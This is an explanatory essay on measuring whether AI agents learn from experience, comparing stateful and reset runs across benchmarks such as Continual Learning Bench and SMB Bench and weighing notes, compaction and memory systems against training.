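The benchmark set at an invented bank is stateless, meaning the model carries nothing over from one task to the next, so an employer can't use its scores to predict how a model would do after a month on the job. To measure that, researchers have to give a system a series of related tasks, let it keep information from each, and check whether the earlier tasks improve its performance on the later ones.

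The difficult part of measuring learning from experience is showing that experience caused the good performance. A system might score well on the tenth task because it learned from the first nine, because it was already good at such tasks, or because the tenth task was easy.

### Gain

In Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues deal with this by running the same system through the same tasks twice. In the first run, the system can carry anything it likes from one task to the next. In the second, they reset it before each task. The gain on task $t$ is

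$$g_t = r_t^{\text{sf}} - r_t^{\text{sl}}$$

where $r_t^{\text{sf}}$ is the system's score in the first (stateful) run and $r_t^{\text{sl}}$ is its score in the second (stateless) run. An easy task is easy in both runs, so its easiness cancels out.

Suppose the wholesaler tries two AI systems on the reports for September to December and marks each report out of 100.

| Month | Stronger system, reset | Stronger system, with experience | Gain | Weaker system, reset | Weaker system, with experience | Gain |
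|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 80 | 80 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| October | 82 | 84 | 2 | 52 | 62 | 10 |
| November | 70 | 72 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| December | 84 | 88 | 4 | 54 | 78 | 24 |
| Average | 79 | 81 | 2 | 49 | 62 | 13 |

The stronger system does better every month, but it would have done nearly as well with no experience. The weaker one learns much more. Its score falls from 62 to 58 in November because that month's spreadsheet was harder, which lowered both systems' scores by 12 points when they were reset. But the weaker system's gain from experience rose that month.

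The stronger system also had less room to improve. To allow for this, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the distance between the average reset score and the best possible score:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}$$

This normalized gain is $2/21$, or about 10%, for the stronger system and $13/51$, or about 25%, for the weaker one. Education researchers have used the same measure to compare physics courses.

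Gain doesn't measure usefulness, so the wholesaler should still prefer the system that performs better in December, even if its gain is smaller. A system that asked the manager about every odd entry, every month, could produce perfect reports with or without a memory, so its gain would be zero. A system that starts out terrible can have a large gain and still produce very bad reports.

### Adapting, retaining and transferring

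An employer may also want to know what kind of learning produced the gain. Suppose the wholesaler switches sales software in January and every column gets a new name. Speed of adaptation is how many reports the system needs before its scores recover. Retention, the opposite of forgetting, is whether it still leaves out the Canadian shipments in June. Transfer is whether experience with the sales report helps with a different job.

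Transfer can also be negative, meaning that a lesson from one task hurts performance on another. The lesson "leave out Canada" would make a report on freight costs wrong, because that report should include Canadian shipments. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found this kind of interference in agents that repair code. When the agents applied each lesson only to the family of tasks it came from, their average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816.

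A system can be good at one of these and bad at another. *Continual World* (2021), a robotics benchmark, tested seven methods of training on one task after another. Most of them limited forgetting. But when practice on task A would have helped with task C, learning an interfering task B in between still reduced the benefit.

Asawa and colleagues split normalized gain into the sum of two parts, stability and plasticity. The conditions change at set points in each series of tasks, for example when a new poker opponent sits down. Stability comes from the first task after each change, when the system can use only what it learned before the change. Plasticity comes from the remaining tasks, when the system has had some feedback under the new conditions. Stability in this sense is closer to transfer than to plain memory, because a system could remember the last opponent perfectly and gain nothing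 against the next.

### Six jobs with something to discover

Stringing existing test problems together wouldn't measure learning from experience. Asawa and colleagues explained in an August talk that solving the first problem in a mathematics competition probably won't help anyone with the second. For Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, they built six new series with 301 tasks in total. Each series contains useful information that stays the same or changes only in part. The model can't know this information from training and isn't told it, but the system can infer it from experience. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that a worker who remembered earlier tasks would improve at them.

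| Job | Tasks | What a system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about an unfamiliar product database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean |
| Fix bugs in two open-source projects | 19 | Where things are in the code and how to test it |
| Monitor a band of radio frequencies | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Forecast furniture sales at three stores | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices |
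| Estimate patients' survival from studies of an invented disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival, although each study names them differently |
| Play poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits |

The database job is the most like office work. For each question, the system can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. A system new to the database has to use queries to find out that the table "g2_reviews" holds reviews of electronics, or that electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. A system that remembers this from earlier questions may need only one query.

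The database changes after question 20. For instance, Electronics gets a new price column, while the old one stays with outdated prices. The system learns that a change has happened but must work out which of its old facts are still true.

### Plain history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and a method for keeping experience. The simplest method left the full history of earlier tasks in the context window. The others were a notepad that the model rewrites as it goes; Mem0, which stores short extracts; ACE, a playbook that grows after each task; and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which shorten their history by compaction.

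In the table below, a normalized reward of 0% is GPT-5.4's score with no experience, and 100% is the best possible score. Gain compares each system with a reset version of the same system.

| Experience kept as | Model | Normalized reward (%) | Normalized gain (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
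| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
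| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

The best system captured about a quarter of the available improvement by keeping its full history. ACE, a system built to manage memory, achieved a third of that gain at twice the cost. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms such systems.

That conclusion is too broad. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had the same gain as full history at the same cost, although its reward was lower. On the benchmark's website, where Asawa and colleagues give slightly different figures for the same systems, Mem0 gained 22.4% and full history 18.9%. The evidence against ACE and the notepad is stronger. Each gained less than full history with the same model, except that the notepad gained slightly more with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

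The averages also combine very different results for the six jobs. Based on the raw scores in Asawa and colleagues' appendix, the top system's normalized gain is 71% for sales forecasting, 23% to 25% for the database, the bug fixes and the radio band, 7% for patient survival and 3% for poker. Nearly half of its average therefore comes from sales forecasting. Part of that gain comes just from saving old data. The imaginary retailer provides one store's figures for the past year and deletes older files, so only a system that kept its own copies can see a longer trend.

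The radio job gives the cleanest comparison, because every system scored about 19.8 out of 90 when reset. With experience, GPT-5.4 reached 46.2 using its full history and stayed at 19.8 using ACE.

In sales, radio and the database, all twelve systems did better with experience. In the other three jobs, systems did worse with experience in 16 of the 36 comparisons. The worst decline was in poker, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's standard bet) over 120 hands when it was reset before every hand, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. On patient survival, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained more from experience than any other system but still had the lowest score, because its score when reset was even lower.

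Small gains and losses in these results may be due to chance. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it, and their margins of error don't include the uncertainty in that single reset run. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages five reset runs, which gives a better baseline for calculating gains and losses.

### Overreacting and failing to connect

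Asawa and colleagues describe two failures in detail. In sales forecasting, one agent decided it had overestimated demand in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 king-size bed frames a year. Its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated demand, so it predicted growth from 321 frames to 580. The score covered 75 forecasts and had barely changed, but the agent replaced its long-run view of New York twice in two rounds.

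The other failure comes from the survival job. By the fifteenth task, the agent had seen earlier studies that recorded family history, education and results of cognitive tests. The new study recorded none of these, so the agent had to rely on the earlier ones for 28 of the 36 patient groups. Instead, it decided that those groups belonged to another study and gave all 28 the same estimate. Asawa and colleagues class this as a failure to adapt, though it looks at least as much like a failure to use what the agent had already learned. In this job, the systems get no score between tasks, which may help explain why none of them learned much there.

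Learning was also uneven between stability, which is how much a system carries over to new conditions, and plasticity, which is how well it adapts to new information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability but adapted less well. Full history and Claude Code adapted best. GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability, so its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

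In the August talk, Asawa and colleagues guessed that old transcripts beat organized notes because a model may be overconfident in what it has already written down and find it harder to revise. Transcripts also benefit from the short run of a few dozen tasks, which leaves much of the history available. The group said transcripts might do worse over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

### No gain scores yet for the newest models

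The newest model in the table dates from April 2026. In late November, Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, so it had no scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) reuses the six jobs but mixes their tasks together and makes them harder. It warns against strictly comparing its results with the original ones.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 lists memory among the model's improved capabilities. Better memory may well raise the model's gain from experience, but the model could also have become better at working without notes. Separating the two improvements would require comparing the model with a reset copy.

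### When someone hands over the right lesson

A system may show no gain because its earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by building series of tasks in which earlier solutions, evidence or procedures are parts of later tasks, and compares them with ordinary series that have no such guarantee. The ordinary series did little to distinguish one memory design from another, while the controlled ones showed more clearly which designs helped an agent learn. A gain near zero on loosely related tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system can't learn.

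Even when a useful lesson exists, the agent has to find it. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE Context Bench* with bug reports that refer to one another. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt older bugs, saved a record of each attempt, and then gave it 99 related bugs with different kinds of access to those records.

| What the agent received | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No past records | 26.26% |
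| All full records, to choose from | 26.26% |
| The full record of the most relevant past attempt | 27.27% |
| All summaries, to choose from | 22.22% |
| The summary of the most relevant past attempt | 34.34% |

The agent did better when given the right summary, but slightly worse than with no past records when it had to choose from the whole collection. It found the right summary for only about 36% of the bugs. Even the right experience helped little as a full record, because the agent had to find the lesson in an average of about 25,600 tokens, compared with 217 for a summary.

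The benefit is modest, with eight more bugs fixed out of 99. On the full set of 376 related bugs, the right summary raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 19.68% to 23.40% and GPT-5.3 Codex's only from 22.60% to 23.94%. Many of these bugs are also more closely related than most tasks at work would be. In at least 113 cases, the original programmers fixed the old bug and the new one with the same code change. On the other hand, Zhu and colleagues didn't remove failed attempts from the records, so a "right" summary could describe a wrong fix.

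Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, tested agents as interns at a simulated company. Their benchmark, Trainee-Bench, combines two to six tasks in each scenario and leaves out information the agent needs, such as a password or a manual, so the agent has to search the files or ask simulated colleagues. GLM-5 completed 45% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 35%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.70 out of 1 on managing its time but only 0.34 on tasks that required it to look for clues.

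In a second experiment, the agents got feedback on every requirement they had missed and wrote down lessons overnight. The next day they did the same kinds of tasks with different details. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. Both improved slightly on hard tasks and got worse on easy ones. Fu and colleagues found that an agent often wrote a lesson about one missed step and then missed a different step the next day.

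The study compared the second day with the first, not with a reset agent on the same second day, so it doesn't measure gain. Some of the fall could come from the changed details. The models are also old, and newer ones might write better lessons.

On a selection of hard tasks, hints from a person raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added 0.04. The comparison is uneven because the hints were designed to make planning easier, so they supplied some of the reasoning the agent would otherwise have had to do. Still, the agent could do much more of the work once someone explained how to approach it, and its own notes didn't provide that guidance.

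### Why the best system cleared 47.67% of levels

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers longer pieces of professional work. It has 120 job assignments, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order, and each level draws on the earlier ones. In one assignment, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design in its chips. The agent first lists the bug fixes in newer versions, then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, checks the security of the result, and writes a notice to customers.

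The best of 17 combinations, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.17% of the 600 levels when it could submit once per level. In a second run, a combination that failed a level received feedback on the general area of its mistake and could revise once. The best combination then passed 47.67% of levels and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 assignments. The median improvement across the 17 combinations was 5.33 percentage points, which could come from the feedback or just from having a second try.

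The 47.67% pass rate counts levels Opus 5 never reached as failures, because an agent that fails one level also fails every level above it. The pass rates imply that Opus 5 reached 378 levels and passed 286 of them, or 76%. It passed 86% of the first levels it attempted, 66% of the second, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. These rates don't decline steadily as experience accumulates, but the later ones are hard to interpret. The upper levels have more requirements, but the agent reaches them only in assignments that suit it.

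These results also don't show how much the agent learned. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that isolating this would take a matched run in which the agent is reset before each assignment. Until someone does that run, the 47.67% figure measures how well the system handles long, connected work, which depends only partly on learning. The harness also matters, since the same six models passed an average of 28.17% of levels in one harness and 16.75% in another.

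### Ninety mornings at a wholesaler

In all of these tests, the agent usually finds out how it did soon after a task, if at all. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a test in which the agent learns of bad results late. The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning it starts a new conversation containing its notes, looks through the sales records and places orders.

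When a shelf is empty, the records don't show what customers would have bought. When a restaurant receives less than it ordered, it cuts its future orders, and the full damage takes weeks to appear. The buyer can cover a shortage with an emergency purchase at about two and a half times the normal price.

Sixteen models played 859 of these quarters. A fixed buying rule that keeps no notes earned an average of $6,412 a quarter, and only three models beat it. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $7,275, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and GPT-6 Astra $7,749. A script based on wholesalers' usual practices earned $10,795.

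Bansal and colleagues looked more closely at nine of the models, using 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 quarters, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. It then protected all six restaurant and catering customers within three mornings in only 12 of those 69. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it that quickly. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned to raise its forecast slightly, but it kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

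In these cases, the model worked out a lesson itself but then misused it. A better memory wouldn't have helped, because the lesson was still in its context window.

Bansal and colleagues also used a measure of learning that resembles gain, comparing each model's behavior in quarters when customers reacted with its behavior at the same businesses when customers didn't. From day 14 onward, the models' protection of customers rose by only 1.5 percentage points more when customers reacted, and no single model showed a clear difference. But by day 14, GPT-6 Astra was already protecting 93.5% of what its customers ordered, and Gemini 4 Argon was protecting all of it. Like the system that always asks the manager, they had little left to learn by this measure.

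### What a real job would add

Most of these series are short. A data engineer might get 40 database questions in a couple of weeks. But the number of tasks matters more than the time they represent. The twelve sales forecasts span twelve imaginary years, and an employee who writes a monthly report also gets only twelve tries a year. For work like that, a short series is a fair test of sample efficiency, but it is a poor test of what happens once a system has accumulated hundreds of lessons and some are out of date.

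Longer tests are starting to appear. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays, and all ten did better with each form of memory than with none. These results are more encouraging than the mixed ones from Continual Learning Bench, but the two tests use different tasks, and it's hard to know how much of the difference that explains.

Tests also differ from real jobs in the feedback they give. The feedback in Trainee-Bench identifies exactly which requirement the agent missed, and in *Continual Learning Exam* it identifies the area of the fault. A manager may say only that a report "feels off", or say nothing for two months and then complain about something else. The tests' more specific feedback probably makes their results too optimistic. But a manager can also explain in one sentence why the Canadian shipments don't count. The bed-frame agent got a single number for 75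 forecasts, and a person who could tell it which forecast was wrong might have stopped it from swinging back and forth.

The biggest gap in these tests is that they don't compare AI systems with people. The main results of Trainee-Bench, SWE Context Bench and *Continual Learning Exam* rank AI systems only against each other, and the "expert" in SMB Bench is a program. Continual Learning Bench's poker job has a simulated expert that knows every opponent's strategy in advance, which no human could. It wins 9.49 big blinds a hand, while the best AI system wins 2.86. Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, is working on human scores for some of the jobs. Until those scores exist, nobody knows whether a new employee's normalized gain on the same tasks would be 30% or 90%.

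## Notes, stored rules and long context as substitutes for learning

Every system in Continual Learning Bench ran on a model with fixed weights, so it could carry what it learned from experience to the next task only as text. Software can pass on that text in several ways, and each loses information at a different point.

### From a correction to a rule

At the wholesaler, the full cycle would go like this:

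1. In October, the model counts the Canadian shipments as sales.
2. The manager corrects it and explains why.
3. At the end of the session, the harness asks the model for a lesson. The model writes, "When totaling sales, leave out shipments to the firm's own branches, such as the one in Canada."
4. The harness saves the lesson outside the model, along with a question that a later session might ask, such as "What counts as a sale?"
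5. In November, the harness loads the lesson into the new session, or the model searches for it.
6. The model applies the lesson and gets the total right.

The lesson can get lost at any step after the manager's reply. The model may record the wrong thing, store it under a question that never comes up, fail to search for it, or find it and misapply it. The wording also affects how widely the lesson applies. The version above, for example, would still work if the firm opened a branch in Mexico.

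### Where the information goes missing

| Method | What reaches the next task | Main ways to lose a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Long context window | The full record of earlier work | The window fills up, or the model overlooks a passage |
| Compaction | A summary of the record | The summary leaves the lesson out |
| Instruction and skill files | What somebody chose to write | Nobody wrote it, or the agent never opens the file |
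| Curated external memory | Short lessons that software extracts, merges and selects | Merging removes the lesson, or the search misses it |

Of the three substitutes, a long context window loses the least information. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put invented facts about drugs in Claude Sonnet 4.5's window and asked the model for individual ones. It answered almost perfectly with up to 7,000 facts, but at 8,000 the text no longer fit and the request failed. The model did worse when it had to combine facts. With 500 facts in the window, it answered only 6 of 19 questions that required two of them, compared with 15 when software looked up the relevant facts first.

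Zahn and Chana calculate that a million-token window holds about 36,000 such facts. A new hire who learned 20 facts every working day would need about seven years to fill it. But raw records of work take up far more room than the facts in them. In a test of coding agents at Amazon, the record of a single bug fix took up 55,000 to 170,000 tokens, so the same window would hold between 6 and 18 of them. Keeping the plain history beat most memory systems in Continual Learning Bench, but a firm can't fit a year of that history in the window.

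Compaction makes room in a model's context by summarizing what is there. Zahn and Chana had the model compress 2,000 facts into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and responded that it didn't have the other 60%. This was a single run with 20 questions, though people cite it as evidence that compaction destroys 60% of a model's knowledge. The summary had room for only about 54 of the facts (3%) word for word, so the 40% score is surprisingly high. In a second test, the same model answered nothing correctly after much milder compression. Both tests also used facts that were all equally important, whereas a real work session contains plenty of information that a summary can safely drop.

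Their other experiment is closer to office work. They scattered 20 unusual project decisions, such as a client's veto of a popular database program, through a long conversation and then summarized it repeatedly. After one round 91% of the decisions survived, after two 62%, and after three 46%. The model had reported when a drug fact was missing, but when it lost a decision it carried on with the usual default, so nobody would notice unless they remembered the decision. Patel had the same problem when Claude Code undid an improvement after compaction. Zahn and Chana were promoting their own storage method, which keeps each fact as a separate database entry and lost none of them.

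Instruction files hold guidance that the harness loads at the start of every session. Programmers often keep one with their code, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed these files and tested their work more thoroughly, but did not solve significantly more tasks.

A skill file contains written instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with templates, examples or small programs, and the agent opens it only when it needs it. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Skill files written by experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When three of the combinations wrote their own skill files before attempting the task, their pass rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no files. Some agents never opened the files they had written, and some followed confidently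 worded but wrong advice in them. These models had no experience of the task to write about, though, so we can infer little from this result about notes written after a month at work.

Curated memory is the most elaborate method and can fail in the most ways. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after every task. One rewrite shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. The paper's system, ACE, avoids this by storing lessons as separate items and adding or correcting a few at a time.

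Condensing an agent's notes can make them less useful even when the result looks good. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write lessons from its practice runs and then reduce them to a short list. The resulting twelve rules read well and raised its score on new tasks by 2.9 points, while keeping all 191 distinct lessons raised it by 9.5 points. Most of the 191 came from a single episode each, which is why the summary had left them out.

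Products now combine several of these methods. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes three that Anthropic offers. Context editing removes old material from the window by fixed rules, context awareness shows the model how much room it has left, and a memory tool lets it create, change and delete files that persist between conversations. Jayaram and colleagues mention another Anthropic feature, "dreaming", which reorganizes an agent's stored memory by keeping the newer of two conflicting entries and deleting outdated ones. IBM has built Jayaram and colleagues' system into its watsonx Orchestrate platform.

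### The same 97 requests, four times each

Tablan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether stored rules can make up for fixed weights. They used the 97 customer-service tasks from *τ-Knowledge*, which are set at a fictional bank, and had each system attempt every task four times. The control could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. The other systems could search the same documents and also had a memory, which started empty.

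After each attempt, the model wrote a rule of the form "when the customer does this, then do that". In one version, it learned only whether the attempt had succeeded. After a failure, the model could record what to avoid but not guess at the right answer. In the other version, after a failure the model also received a correction listing all the actions that would have solved the task.

| Model | What it had besides the documents | Attempts passed | Tasks solved at least once |
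|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Nothing | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Rules from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Rules from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's finished rules | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rules from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's finished rules | 31.4% | 46 |

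Verdicts alone raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the control's, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. These averages include the first attempt, when the memory held nothing about the task. With corrections, Sonnet 5 passed 26 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth.

The models may have been looking up answers. Each task appeared three more times, and after a failure the model had to copy the decisive actions from the correct solution into its rule word for word. The software rejected any rule that lacked a required detail and prompted the model to try again.

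Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved a little differently each time, so the model still had to recognize the situation. They also point out that each model benefited from the other's rules. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, so this shows that a different model can use the rules, but not whether they help with other tasks. With Sonnet 5's rules, Mistral Large did slightly better than Sonnet 5 had done without any, but this might be because the rules contained the answers to those tasks.

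First attempts are a better test of whether the stored rules taught the models something general about the bank. Every task ran once before any task ran twice, so by late in the first round the memory held rules from dozens of other tasks. Even so, first attempts went barely better than the control's. Mistral Large passed 9 with corrections and 5 with verdicts, compared with 6 for the control. Sonnet 5 passed 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that each task depends on its own rule.

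So the gain comes almost entirely from remembering how to handle a particular request. That is still useful, because bank customers often repeat the same requests. But Mistral Large with corrections passed only 18 of 97 second attempts, even though the memory should have held a rule for practically every task after the first round. Many of these tasks require a long series of correct changes, and a one-sentence rule may not cover them all.

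The experiment probably makes the method look better than it is, because the feedback was always right and included a complete list of correct actions, which a manager seldom supplies. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. They have released their data and software, but they ran each condition only once.

### Lessons that help with new tasks

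Researchers have to test an agent on tasks it hasn't seen to find out whether its notes can give it a skill. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a stream of different tasks on websites. The agent had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded. It wrote down strategies from its successes and warnings from its failures, and searched these notes before each new task.

The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every task was new, so the agents couldn't have been reusing stored answers, though many tasks took place on the same websites. In a harder test with unfamiliar kinds of website, the share of correct steps rose by three to five percentage points, but the agents still completed fewer than 2% of whole tasks.

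ACE has also improved results on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues let an agent practice in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, payments and shopping, and then tested it on different tasks in the same apps. It completed 76.2% of them, up from 63.7%. The IBM group, which was promoting a competing system, tested ACE with a newer model and measured a gain of 8.4 points, close to its own system's 9.5. ACE did much worse in Continual Learning Bench. One likely reason is that AppWorld's apps stay the same, so lessons about how they work remain useful.

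*Memory Tax* (2026) compared ReasoningBank and three similar methods, which distill lessons from past tasks, with simply retrieving the records of similar tasks. Distilled lessons could do better than retrieved records on web tasks, but several of the methods did worse on tool-calling tasks.

Notes written from bad feedback can be worse than no notes. On a task of labeling figures in company accounts, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it received the right answer after each item. Without those answers, it lowered accuracy to 67.3%. ReasoningBank, however, improved on the shopping tasks even though its judgments of its own success were right only about 73% of the time. Vague comments from a manager might be enough in some jobs but fill the memory with mistakes in others.

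A lesson can also be wrong even when many runs lead to it. Many of the IBM agent's practice runs led to the same rule for apps that show long lists one page at a time, which was to keep going until a page has fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20. In one app the limit was 5, so the agent saw five items on the first page, concluded it had reached the end and missed the rest. It had passed that task without the rule. Jayaram and colleagues corrected the rule by hand and now say they wouldn't run such a memory unattended without some check on whether its lessons are correct or current.

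### Teaching the saxophone by letter

Patel's saxophone comparison, from his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), is the best-known argument that notes can't replace learning. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines students who each get one attempt and notes on earlier students' mistakes. Nobody learns to play, however good the notes become. In his view, such notes were the only way users could teach a model anything.

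The comparison applies to a job if three conditions hold: the job depends on a skill that words can't convey, the model lacks that skill at the start, and only written instructions can carry over from one session to the next.

The assumption that a session can leave only written instructions is too strict. It can also leave examples, such as the paragraphs Patel rewrote, and a model can learn from them a style that the author couldn't describe. It can even leave a working program, which a saxophone student can't inherit. If the model writes a script that subtracts shipments to the firm's own branches, the script will do so every month.

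The assumption that the model starts without the skill matters more. A model that has never seen the wholesaler's spreadsheet is still very good at spreadsheets. It is like an experienced saxophonist who fills in with an unfamiliar band for one night and can manage with sheet music and a page about how the band ends its songs. The notes are enough because the saxophonist has already practiced for years, and training gives the model the same kind of preparation.

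The evidence favors Patel when the skill really is missing. Jayaram and colleagues found that notes mostly turned near misses into successes. With notes, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 81.2% to 97.9% on tasks of medium difficulty. The weaker gpt-oss-120b also improved overall, but it completed only 9.5% of the hardest scenarios with notes, up from 4.8% without them. The researchers advise companies not to expect memory to make a model succeed at tasks that it can't do at all.

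Some jobs depend more than others on knowledge that words can't convey. Written instructions can't fully teach someone to ride a bicycle, which is Polanyi's example, or to play the saxophone, but the rule about Canada fits in a sentence.

### Whether better models make better use of notes

The optimistic view is that notes will improve as models do. To write a good note, a model has to work out what information a fresh session will lack and which parts of it will matter, and to use one, it has to recognize when the note applies. Both skills are difficult, but developers can train them, and *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) describes a method for training models to write and read memory files. Notes also outlast the model that wrote them, so when the wholesaler switches to a better model, the new one can correct the old notes and add to them. If this continued for several releases,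 the result might look a lot like an employee who learns, even though no model's weights ever changed at the firm.

In his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning.

Some of the evidence supports this view. Corrections raised Sonnet 5's success rate by 14.9 points and Mistral Large's by 10.6. Mistral Large also improved more with Sonnet 5's rules than with the rules it wrote itself. At IBM, the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving as lessons were added to its context window, up to 191. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did best with about 29 selected lessons and lost part of the benefit when given all 199.

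Other results point the opposite way. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did better with skill files learned from experience than with none, but that stronger models didn't consistently write better ones. The Amazon study, *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026), gave coding agents short, structured notes about a related bug. The notes helped moderately capable models, but Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 47.5% to 39.4%, based on a single run. A strong agent that has already found the bug has little to gain from notes on a different one, and they may mislead it.

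Chen and colleagues' study also weakens an earlier result in favor of notes. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed more bugs when it received the right summary of a past bug. When Chen and colleagues repeated this with the same model in a different harness, the agent fixed 23.2% of the bugs with or without the summary. Their structured notes did slightly better, at 27.6% compared with 24.9% over three runs, but the difference could be chance. The notes also cut costs by 17%.

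Strong models may gain less from notes in these tests because they already have more of the public expertise that skill files contain. In the same harness, skill files raised Opus 4.7's pass rate by 11.1 points and the newer Opus 4.8's by 8.4. But a model can't learn from public text that the wholesaler has a branch in Canada. That note shouldn't become less useful as models improve, and it could become more useful if they also get better at applying what they read. The tests on bugs and public skills can't show whether this is true, because they contain little that only an insider would know.

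### Handover files

Employees going on leave often write a handover file for whoever covers for them. How well the replacement does with it is a fair guide to how well notes would work for a model. If a competent temp could take over with ten pages and a folder of examples, notes can mostly substitute for learning on the job. If the firm would rather wait for the employee to come back, the job depends more on skills that take practice, like playing the saxophone.

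Written notes can hand over nearly all of what is needed to produce the wholesaler's sales report, because the task repeats every month, its rules can be put into sentences, and someone can check the total. Customer support is similar where the same requests recur, although a support agent also has to follow the rules it is given. The tests suggest that repetition matters a great deal. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) found that memory helped most when new tasks resembled old ones, and Zhong and colleagues found gains on tasks with clear, reusable steps but difficulty with open-ended ones.

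A handover file for maintaining a large software project would be incomplete on the first day, because nobody could list every odd line of code in advance. The model could fill the gaps over time by recording each explanation as it came up, but these notes would help only if the model could find the right one among hundreds a year later.

A salesperson's ability to hear that a restaurant is about to stop paying is much more like the saxophonist's skill. A model would have to learn it from past calls and their outcomes, which begins to resemble practice.

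Patel's video editor does both kinds of work. A file could hold the channel's caption style and the list of words to bleep out. Fifty rough cuts with Patel's comments might convey some of the editor's sense of timing. But by Patel's estimate of how many tokens video uses, one long episode would fill even the largest Claude context window. The model would so have to work from transcripts and written comments, which leave out most of the timing.

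## Training the model on the work it has done

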